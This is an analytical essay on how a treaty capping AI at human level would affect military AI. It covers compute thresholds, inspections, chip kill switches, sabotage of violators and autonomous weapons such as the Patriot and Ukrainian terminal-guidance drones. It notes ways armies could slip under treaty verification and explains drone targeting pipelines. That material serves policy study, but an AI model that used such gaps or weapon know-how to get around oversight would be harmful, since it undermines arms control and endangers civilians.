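# Military and intelligence uses of AI under a ban on superhuman systems

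## What a human-level ceiling is and which military uses fall below it

A capability ceiling is an agreed limit that would keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or below roughly the ability of human experts. Its advocates want to stop companies and governments from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call for such a prohibition. Around the same time, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

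Armed forces already use a lot of AI, and did so long before anyone drafted a treaty banning superhuman systems. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a survey by a Harvard study group, describes a US program from the late 1980s that planned the transport of troops and supplies, and current software that helps pick out targets from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Some military AI systems are narrow, meaning they do one task or a few, such as recognising vehicles in images. Others are general-purpose models, today usually large language models, which people can use for many tasks without rebuilding them.

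If states agreed on a ceiling and kept to it, the effect on the dangers of military AI might differ for arms races, escalation and automated command. In an arms race, rivals arm in response to each other. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Under automated command, machine output in effect settles military decisions, even if a person formally approves them.

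### What the ceiling could limit

No single measurement can show whether a machine is at "human level." Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for preventing the development of AI beyond human ability but finds the phrase unusable as it stands. People differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, and a machine will be far ahead of them on some dimensions of intelligence and well behind on others. A treaty therefore has to specify what it limits.

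A human-level ceiling could limit general ability. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Aguirre looks for a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Writers differ a good deal on how high to set the line. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans, so a machine that only equalled the best expert in every field would fall well short of it.

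A ceiling could also apply task by task, so that no system may beat the best people at anything. Developers passed this ceiling years ago, although it is perhaps what "no better than a human" first suggests. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a well-known table of AI levels that lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and general superintelligence as not yet achieved. Aguirre thinks engineers could probably train a narrow system to do better than people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task they can do.

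The remaining candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is an indirect measure of ability, but inspectors can count it. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for risky models, and records a dispute over whether to count only the first large training run or also the compute used to improve and run the model afterward. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 81 times as much compute at the start, so they want to restrict research on algorithms too.

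A ship's missile-defence gun detects an incoming missile by radar, computes its path and fires faster than any person could react. A limit on general ability allows this gun, since it can do nothing else. A task-by-task limit forbids it because it is designed to beat human reactions. Whether a compute limit allows it depends on how engineers built it. If they wrote the control program by hand, there is no training run to count, and if they added a trained image recogniser, its training run was probably tiny compared with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The same is true of an attack drone that flies better than any pilot (Aguirre lists drone racing among the contests that machines already win).

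The proposals by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues both rely on general ability and compute, so a narrow military system can be superhuman at its one job and still fall below the ceiling. Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI should exclude "obviously-safe" software such as image recognition. That is reasonable if the worry is superintelligence, but weapons also use image recognition to find targets such as tanks.

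### Why a merely expert machine changes war

Aguirre lists several advantages that a machine would have over a person even if the two were equally skilled. The machine does not tire, its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned, and it runs faster with more computing power.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this matters. An army wants to watch 1,000 video feeds around the clock, which comes to 8.76 million hours of video a year. An analyst who watches one feed at a time, eight hours a day for 220 days a year, covers 1,760 hours. The army therefore needs about 5,000 analysts, who cost about $500 million a year at $100,000 each. If software exactly as good as one of these analysts cost $1 per hour of video, a thousand copies would cost $8.76 million a year. At $10 an hour, they would still cost less than a fifth as much as the analysts.

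Some people are still needed to review the software's alerts. If each of the 1,000 feeds produces one alert an hour and each alert takes a minute to review, the work comes to 400 hours a day, which requires a staff of about 83. That is about one-sixtieth of the original 5,000 analysts, with no gain in skill. The reviewers see only what the software flags. The 1,000 copies of one program will also tend to make the same mistake on every feed where the circumstances recur, whereas 5,000 analysts make different mistakes.

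The running cost would probably fall too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year even if the best models stop improving. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. The estimate combines gains from better hardware (about 1.5 times a year) and more efficient algorithms (about 3 times a year). A ceiling that also froze research on algorithms would remove much of the algorithmic gain, and with hardware gains alone the same job would still cost nearly $90 million after six years. The cost of expert-level military AI would therefore depend quite a lot on the terms of the ceiling.

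Genewein and colleagues make an exception for adversarial situations, where only the best models may be good enough, and war is among the most adversarial situations there are. But if the ceiling binds both sides, neither can get a much better model than the other. They would presumably compete less on how smart their models are and more on how many copies they run, how fast the copies run, and how closely they tie them to sensors and weapons.

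Copying also makes it less clear what the ceiling limits. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI systems among the possible routes to superintelligence, and a limit on each machine does not determine what ten thousand of them can do together. Aguirre would cap the computation used to run AI as well as to train it, partly to stop systems from operating too quickly. Of the limits discussed so far, only a cap on the computation used to run AI would directly reduce the number of copies or their speed.

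### The targeting cycle and the person in it

Armed forces break an attack into steps and can use AI in each one. The usual list of steps goes back to a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the planet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the Air Force later added "engage" and "assess".

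| Step | What happens | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect a possible target | Intelligence analysis: software scans video, images and intercepts |
| Fix | Staff confirm what it is and exactly where | Intelligence analysis and targeting: software compares sources and nominates targets |
| Track | Sensors keep it in view | Narrow systems follow it from frame to frame |
| Target | Staff check the rules, choose a weapon and get approval | Targeting and decision support: software ranks targets and proposes options |
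| Engage | Forces attack | Autonomous weapons |
| Assess | Staff find out what the attack did | Intelligence analysis: software compares images from before and after |

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It therefore carries out more steps than its row in the table suggests, often all those from find to engage. Decision support also has uses outside the table, including campaign planning, war games and advice to leaders in a crisis.

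The targeting cycle runs at very different speeds. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, in which planners usually take 72 to 96 hours to prepare a day's air operations, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets found too late for the plan and may leave only minutes to act. Cheap expert-level software mostly increases the number of targets in deliberate targeting, while in dynamic targeting it saves time.

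Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, describes an airstrike in which most of the delay came before the bomber was diverted. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders diverted a B-1 bomber about 48 minutes later, and it had struck by 3 p.m. Checking a report, finding the nearest bomber and getting approval are staff work, and software no better than a good staff officer could speed them up. It would not have made the report true, though. Hussein survived, and US troops captured him that December.

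People usually describe whether a person still decides in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system attacks only if a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it attacks unless the person watching calls it off. The missile-defence gun in its automatic mode needs a human on the loop, because the missile would arrive before a person could approve firing. The Belfer Center observes that faster fusion of sensor data is forcing militaries to reconsider what role people should have in these decisions.

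These labels describe who can stop an attack, but not how long that person has or what she knows. The reviewers in the video example are in the loop for every alert, but they have only a minute for each and can't see anything the software passed over. If they also tend to accept the software's output (automation bias), their approval may have very little effect on the decision. Command would then be automated even with a human in the loop. Air Force doctrine warns of a similar problem in its own staffs, where people absorbed in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

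### What armed forces would already hold

If a ceiling were agreed in 2026, some very capable models would already exist. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow, moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let users gain privileges they should not have. The work on Linux flaws is already close to military work.

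The safest reading of these results is that today's best models match or beat specialists at some tasks an army cares about, and that nobody has established the full list of such tasks. The results don't show that models beat human experts in general. Several come from the developers' own reports. Others can check a proof or a program, but it is much harder to check whether a truck carries rockets or vegetables, and success at mathematics is weak evidence that a model can tell.

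Existing models would stay in use. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose apply mainly to new training, and they say that controls on running existing models would have to be more invasive. Use would not be confined to the great powers, because states that cannot afford to train their own models can license one, as the Belfer Center points out.

### Three senses of "left intact"

A ceiling can leave a military use intact in the sense that no rule forbids the use, that the use needs no forbidden capability, or that the military still has a motive for it. Using expert-level software to watch video feeds is intact in all three senses. Under a task-by-task limit, the missile-defence gun is illegal and depends on the ability the limit rules out, but the navy wants it as much as before.

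Some military uses that the treaty allows could require training that it prohibits. Suppose an army wants to retrain an existing model on years of battlefield data. The treaty may not restrict military planning, but Scher and colleagues would set a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on retraining older models, and a large enough project would exceed it. A machine strategist better than any general staff is a harder problem. The ceiling rules it out, but states would still want one, which gives them a reason to cheat.

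Arms races depend most on motives, and a ceiling would affect some motives more than others. Aguirre thinks governments race partly because they privately expect AI beyond human level to transform war as nuclear weapons did, and fear that a rival will build it first. A ceiling that each side could verify should weaken that fear. It would do much less to weaken the wish to strike before the enemy moves or to watch more ground with fewer people, both of which existing software already helps with.

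## What proposed agreements would forbid, permit and inspect

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits how developers train models, where states keep AI chips and what researchers may study. None of its fifteen articles restricts a weapon. Armed forces come up mostly in the notes, which discuss how to inspect data centres that militaries and intelligence agencies would rather keep closed. The treaty's effect on military AI therefore depends on which military systems fall under each limit.

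Scher and colleagues propose a stricter ceiling than the level of human experts. They want to halt AI development before anyone builds a system that matches people at everything, because such a system could automate AI research and lead quickly to superintelligence. An agreement with a looser ceiling would therefore permit any military software that their draft permits, unless it also limited what people may do with AI systems of any capability.

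### What counts as forbidden AI

Article II defines AI so broadly that it covers an autonomous weapon, a convoy planner and, as Scher and colleagues admit, perhaps a spellchecker. The broad definition has few consequences by itself, because Article I bans only superintelligence and work that materially advances toward it. No targeting program comes close to the draft's definition of superintelligence.

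Article IV limits new training to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and retraining of older models to 10<sup>23</sup>. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring to train a model with more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, up to these limits. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

A developer who breaks these limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever the model is for. An army that broke them with a targeting model would therefore face the same accusation as a secret superintelligence project.

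Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The article does not require these applications to be peaceful. The technical body that runs the treaty could also authorise training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, which militaries could probably use in combat zones.

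### How little computing a weapon needs

The treaty measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which nearly any army could afford.

Training an image recogniser takes far less computation than the amount at which monitoring begins, as an example with round but typical numbers shows. A medium-sized recogniser performs perhaps 25 billion operations to learn from one picture. Running a million pictures through it 100 times would take 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in under three minutes. For a larger project, an army might use a network ten times as demanding and show it 100 million pictures of vehicles ten times each. That would take 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP,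 or a little over four hours on the same chips, which is a fortieth of the monitoring threshold.

Flying a drone also takes surprisingly little computing power. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that steers itself using only its camera, motion sensors and onboard computer. One neural network finds the corners of the racing gates in the camera image, and other software combines this with the motion data to locate the drone. A second network, with just two layers, turns that information into steering commands. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for moving toward the next gate and keeping it in view. The researchers then flew the real drone, recorded how its behaviour differed from the simulation, corrected the simulator and trained the network further.

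Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. An evenly matched racer would win at least 15 about one time in five, so the wins alone don't show that Swift was the better pilot. But its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second, and its laps were faster on average and more consistent. It also reacts in 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots.

If all of Swift's training had kept one H100 working at full speed for a week, it would have used 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about a seventeenth of the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which monitoring begins. The real figure is almost certainly much lower, because the network is so small.

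Swift had a map of the track, relied on the place looking as it did during training, and took no account of its opponent. An attack drone has to cope with unfamiliar ground and an enemy who hides and jams signals, and training for that would need more computing. An army could still use sixteen times the generous estimate of Swift's training compute before it had to report the training.

Developers used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3 and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train gpt-oss-120B, two language models that anyone can download. Under the treaty, nobody could train another like them from scratch without a special exemption. But between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using those already published.

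| System or limit | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Image recogniser (example) | 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3 minutes |
| Large vehicle recogniser (example) | 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4 hours |
| Swift (generous estimate) | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 11 hours |
| *Monitoring begins* | 10<sup>22</sup> | 7 days |
| *Limit on retraining existing models* | 10<sup>23</sup> | 73 days |
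| *Limit on training new models* | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 years |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 years |

The treaty would therefore have little effect on software that finds a target or steers toward it. It would mostly slow improvements in language models, which armies want for summarising intelligence and drafting plans.

### Retraining in front of a rival

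If new large models were banned, an army that wanted better planning software would probably retrain an old one. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of a word or image). At that rate, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is enough to retrain a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens. That is roughly the text of a million books, which is more than most armies have in written reports.

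If each second of video becomes 250 tokens, however, the army with 1,000 video feeds would collect about eight trillion tokens of footage a year, and training on eight days of it would reach the limit. The army could instead train a narrow recogniser on the footage. It might also retrain the large model in instalments, since Article IV limits each run and has no rule for adding successive runs together.

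The approval process would probably bother armies more than the limit on training compute. For any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the developer must give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data and code. US and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then both approve the run in writing, so a Chinese inspector could stop the US Army from retraining a planning model on its own battlefield records. Scher and colleagues propose safeguards, such as logging who looks at the data and forbidding inspectors to take any of it away. Even so, it is hard to imagine a general staff agreeing to this, and it would be natural for one to keep its runs small or hide them.

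*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. It has the same training limits but gives the job to an international agency, which could not pass information about a declared run to other states unless it found a violation. Armies might accept that more readily, if they trusted the agency.

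### Chips and inspectors

Article V requires states to keep any cluster of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s at a declared site. They must register the location and type of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving them. A field headquarters moves on shorter notice than that, but it could stay under the threshold. The parameters of gpt-oss-120B take up about 60 gigabytes at half a byte each, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a headquarters could run its own language model on a single chip that nobody inspects.

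Article V might also cover some weapons. A cluster includes chips that are in the same place or work together over a network, and the definition of an AI chip is broad enough to include the processors in drones. If each drone carried a thirtieth of an H100's capacity, a depot with 1,000 of them would hold the equivalent of 33 H100s. The drones would then have to stay at a declared site under monitoring, which would make them difficult to use in a war. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend this, and military negotiators would surely ask for an exemption.

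At the declared sites, Article VII provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect militaries and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring, but they insist on some verification and worry that special treatment could make the treaty look unfair. If the technical body cannot establish what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

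Inspectors would look for forbidden training. If they found that a military data centre only ran an existing model, they would be satisfied, even if that model was choosing targets. A rival would therefore learn almost nothing about a country's automated command from its full compliance. Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to monitor what existing models do than to detect the training of new ones. They accept this gap because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. The 2026 results described earlier make that judgement look less safe. If it proved wrong, inspectors would have to examine what the models were doing, and militaries would lose far more of their privacy.

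Some of the safeguards could make a crisis worse. Article VII allows for chips that the treaty's Executive Council can disable remotely. The council starts with the United States and China as its only members and acts by consensus, so neither could use this power alone. But Scher and colleagues also mention possibly adding switches that would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. If those clusters ran air-defence or intelligence software, the switches would be most valuable in the first minutes of a war, and each country would have reason to fear that the other would use its switch first.

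The limits on chips themselves would do more to slow an arms race. The Executive Council could cap yearly chip production at enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. Article VIII would restrict work on faster or more efficient AI chips, which also matters for small drones because they can carry only limited weight and battery. If the treaty stopped all progress in chips and algorithms, the $1 billion job from the previous section would still cost about $1 billion six years later. Expert-level software would stay expensive to copy, although a government that felt threatened could still take chips from civilian users for its army.

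### The promises that come before the treaty

The draft's only rules on use are in an appendix about how the United States and China might move toward the treaty in stages. In the first stage, they would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, which the appendix does not list, and never to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. This would build on a 2024 agreement in which the two countries restricted AI control over nuclear weapons. In the second stage, they would set up secure lines between senior officials and confidentially tell each other once a year the purposes and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems.

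These early promises would probably matter more for escalation than the fifteen articles that follow, because they deal with what an armed force does with its AI. Scher and colleagues call the stages a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and the articles do not repeat the promises about use. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover separate matters, so weapons could have their own treaty. States already discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

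### Whether a halt would calm the rivalry

Scher and colleagues worry mainly about humans losing control of AI, but they claim a halt would also reduce other dangers, including geopolitical destabilisation. They have in mind AI that weakens nuclear deterrence and tempts states to strike first. They don't argue this claim at length, and whether it holds depends on which kinds of AI would weaken deterrence.

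In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI might reveal the positions of submarines, find mobile missile launchers or make missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. They also expect superintelligence to speed up military invention, including weapons that nobody has thought of. A ceiling would block superintelligence and remove much of the fear of sudden surprise. It would not block a program that looks for missile launchers in satellite images, since an army could train a very large image recogniser without reporting it. The claim that a ceiling would prevent these dangers is therefore fairly convincing for unforeseen weapons, but much less so for gradual improvements in finding what the enemy has hidden.

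A treaty might also improve relations by making rivals work together. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, compares the treaty to wartime alliances between enemies. The Western Allies joined the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. These cases make cooperation between the United States and China look less far-fetched, but they offer little hope of avoiding an arms race. As MIRI acknowledges, coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and the Chinese parties resumed their civil war soon after Japan's defeat. Members of such a coalition would have good reason to keep arming against each other with everything the treaty allowed.

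### Attacks on violators

Enforcement adds a danger of its own, because Article XII allows a state with credible evidence that someone is building or about to build superintelligence to sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in emergencies, the state must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation.

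Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Unlike Iran and Iraq, China and the United States have nuclear weapons. If one of them bombed a data centre in the other, the victim would have to decide quickly whether the attack was aimed at a training run or was the start of a war. The promise not to retaliate would count for little if the data centre also ran military software, because the attack would have damaged the victim's defences whatever its purpose.

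The treaty would leave states little time to avoid a mistake. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three hours and reach 10<sup>26</sup> in twelve days. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues recognise that if many chips remain, a state may be able to build superintelligence too quickly to be stopped, but they hope that strong verification will deal with this.

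The procedures for settling the facts are also weak in the most important cases, those involving China or the United States. The Executive Council must agree by consensus before it orders a surprise inspection, so each country could block an inspection of itself. The council reviews attacks afterward, but under the same rule it could not condemn an attack by either country without the attacker's consent. The version of the draft connected with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would have a council of fifteen that could order inspections by majority vote. This seems safer, but neither power seems likely to accept being outvoted. A dissatisfied state could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters, including any that its armed forces depended on, so it might prefer to stay and cheat secretly.

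MIRI's *Summary* of the draft defends the arrangement by arguing that states might attack anyway once they understood the danger. The treaty at least gives them inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly exit to try first. The argument is reasonable if leaders would otherwise be willing to bomb each other's data centres. If they would not, Article XII gives them a legal justification for attacking that they lacked before.

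Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack already exists without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. They doubt a voluntary halt would work, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

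Inspectors could partly address the worry about secret work. MIRI doubts that deterrence is enough, since some powerful people may want superhuman AI so badly that no threat would stop them. Both approaches are weak in a crisis because they rely on one nuclear power being able to attack another's computers without starting a larger war.

Alongside their scheme, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend adopting AI-enabled weapons and carefully bringing AI into command and control. States would punish a rush to superintelligence but compete in everything below it. They also describe how automated command could emerge from this competition. A force without AI is outmatched by one that uses it, so commanders hand over decisions one by one to save time, and each step looks sensible when they take it. This process does not require AI that is better than a human expert.

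### Stricter and looser proposals

The shorter treaty drafted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) bans the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of any system above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An army that had downloaded DeepSeek-V3 would have to delete it under this treaty, but could keep it under Scher and colleagues' proposal. Miotti's treaty also bans human-level AI regardless of compute, so general-purpose systems would have to stay below the abilities of the people they assist. Developers would have to follow safety regulations from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP upward. Both image recognisers in the table fall below that threshold, as does Swift, even on the generous estimate.

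Miotti's draft could reach further, because it also forbids military use of "other forms of highly dangerous" AI and defines dangerous systems to include those that pose severe risks to national security. Any effective weapon poses a security risk to someone, so a state could argue that the phrase covers its rival's autonomous weapons. The draft leaves states to settle such disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. It also has them promise to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race. The nuclear powers made a very similar promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 but still have nuclear weapons.

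The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, is much looser. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing so. It has no thresholds or inspectors, and a government could endorse it while building every military system described so far.

Aguirre's proposal comes closer to addressing automated command, because it covers systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-steering attack drone is highly autonomous but can do only one thing, so the proposal would not cover it. A general-purpose model that ran a military campaign without waiting for approval would be both autonomous and general, and if it planned as well as a good staff, it might well be intelligent enough to be covered. An army could get around this by having an officer approve every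 order, which would formally remove the autonomy even if the officer had only a minute for each one. Aguirre's cap on the computation used to run AI might help, since a slower system would leave the officer more time to think.

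## Autonomous weapons in use and the capability they need

Armed forces have used weapons that pick their own targets since around 1980, long before anyone trained a large neural network. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a missile-defence gun. Its search radar measures the speed and heading of approaching objects, and its software compares them with limits the crew set in advance. If an object falls within them, the gun's tracking radar follows the object and the outgoing bullets, and the gun corrects its aim until their paths meet.

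Israel's Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, is a small aircraft with a warhead that attacks enemy air defences. It circles over an area until it picks up pulses matching a radar on its stored list, then dives at the source. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats the Harpy as an early lethal autonomous weapon whose simple tracking made it predictable. But it is predictable mainly because it senses so little, and it cannot detect, for example, that a radar stands beside a hospital.

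### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is also mostly automatic. Its software sorts radar tracks into aircraft and several types of missile by their speed, height and flight path. The operator is on the loop in automatic mode and in the loop in semi-automatic mode.

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the Patriot's own radar. British investigators found that the rules for recognising such missiles covered types from all over the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq might have. The Tornado also failed to respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault. The battery had no direct link to its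 headquarters because the equipment had not yet arrived, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Soon afterward, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him, and he destroyed the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, after its software misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

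A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the army had trained operators to trust a largely automatic system. It also counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. When real missiles are so rare, a large share of alarms can be false even if the software is very accurate. Suppose every flight passed a Patriot radar once and the software mistook one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. It would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A better classifier would have helped, but so would narrower rules or a working link to headquarters.

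### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video. The radio link is their weak point. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report based on dozens of interviews, describes Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone therefore tends to lose contact with its pilot just before impact. The signal can also lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres.

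Terminal guidance replaces the pilot for this last stretch. It works roughly as follows:

1. The pilot flies toward the target, finds it in the video and puts a cursor on it. According to Janes, a defence publisher, operators typically do this 500 to 1,000 metres away, about where Russian tactical jamming begins.
2. The pilot flips a switch, and the onboard computer stores the part of the image under the cursor.
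3. In each new video frame, a tracking program finds the area that best matches the stored one. In the system made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, a neural network also redraws the target's outline as its apparent size and angle change.
4. A second program turns the target's position in the picture into steering commands, so that the drone keeps turning toward it and dives.
5. When jamming cuts the link, the drone continues, because steps 3 and 4 don't need the pilot.

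The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near the Russian border. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from hitting a warehouse that a Russian drone team seemed to be using. A pilot called Lipa then tried a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. He and his navigator agreed on the building, and he released the drone from manual control. It lost contact on the way down but still hit the wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed anyone inside.

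The pilot now decides to attack earlier in the flight. Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could at first guide a drone over the last 400 metres to its target, and by summer 2025 it could do so over the last 2,000. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 72 seconds to fly that distance. If a bus stops next to the target after the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack.

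The computers that do this work are small and cheap. The Fourth Law's module, a camera with a computer board, costs $50 to $100. The New York Times found many Ukrainian drones running on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi. Russian designers use the Jetson Orin, which Nvidia sells for robots and similar devices. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the module in one Russian drone, the MS001, can perform 67 trillion operations a second. Nearly sixty of these modules would match one H100, so an army could keep more than 900 such drones in one place before it reached the threshold of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

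The AI models are also small. Ukrainian companies train them on small datasets, often starting from free software, so that they run on cheap chips and engineers can update them quickly. CSIS reports that a team in Ukraine's defence ministry analysed drone footage much more accurately with several specialised models than with one comprehensive model.

A drone that follows a target someone has marked is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person selected the target. But little would have to change to make it one. Software by the Ukrainian company ZIR System already detects infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars and locks on to them from a kilometre away. If its makers removed the step that asks a person for approval, the same hardware and model could select targets too. It might select them badly, but it could do so without any increase in general ability.

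Narrow systems also guide drones deep into Russia. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of onboard software that locates the drone when satellite navigation fails, by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite pictures. CSIS says that flight plans usually contain more than 1,000 waypoints, to avoid air defences. One drone, the Lyutyi, reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, although pilots mostly flew its final approach by hand. These drones did not need a frontier model, yet they let a state without nuclear weapons hit strategic targets more than 1,000 km inside a nuclear power, which may change the risk of escalation.

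### Hit rates, and who supplies them

CSIS estimates that ordinary drones succeed about 10 to 20 percent of the time and drones with autonomous navigation about 70 to 80 percent. The figures come from its interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in high figures. Front-line operators told CSIS that most first-person-view (FPV) drone missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. The success rate with autonomous navigation is therefore about five times that of ordinary drones overall, but only about twice that of ordinary drones flown by very skilled pilots.

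CSIS adds that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures follow from the hit rates, so they are not separate confirmation. An army needs about eight drones per hit at a 12 percent hit rate and about 1.3 at 75 percent.

Other published figures are largely inconclusive. Ryan Tseng, the president of the drone company Shield AI, told Aviation Week that munitions using its software hit at least 75 percent of the time, while jamming had pushed GPS-guided munitions below 5 percent. Those are a vendor's data about its own product. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives 80 percent as what new drones could achieve if they worked. An officer who integrates new technology into a Ukrainian brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

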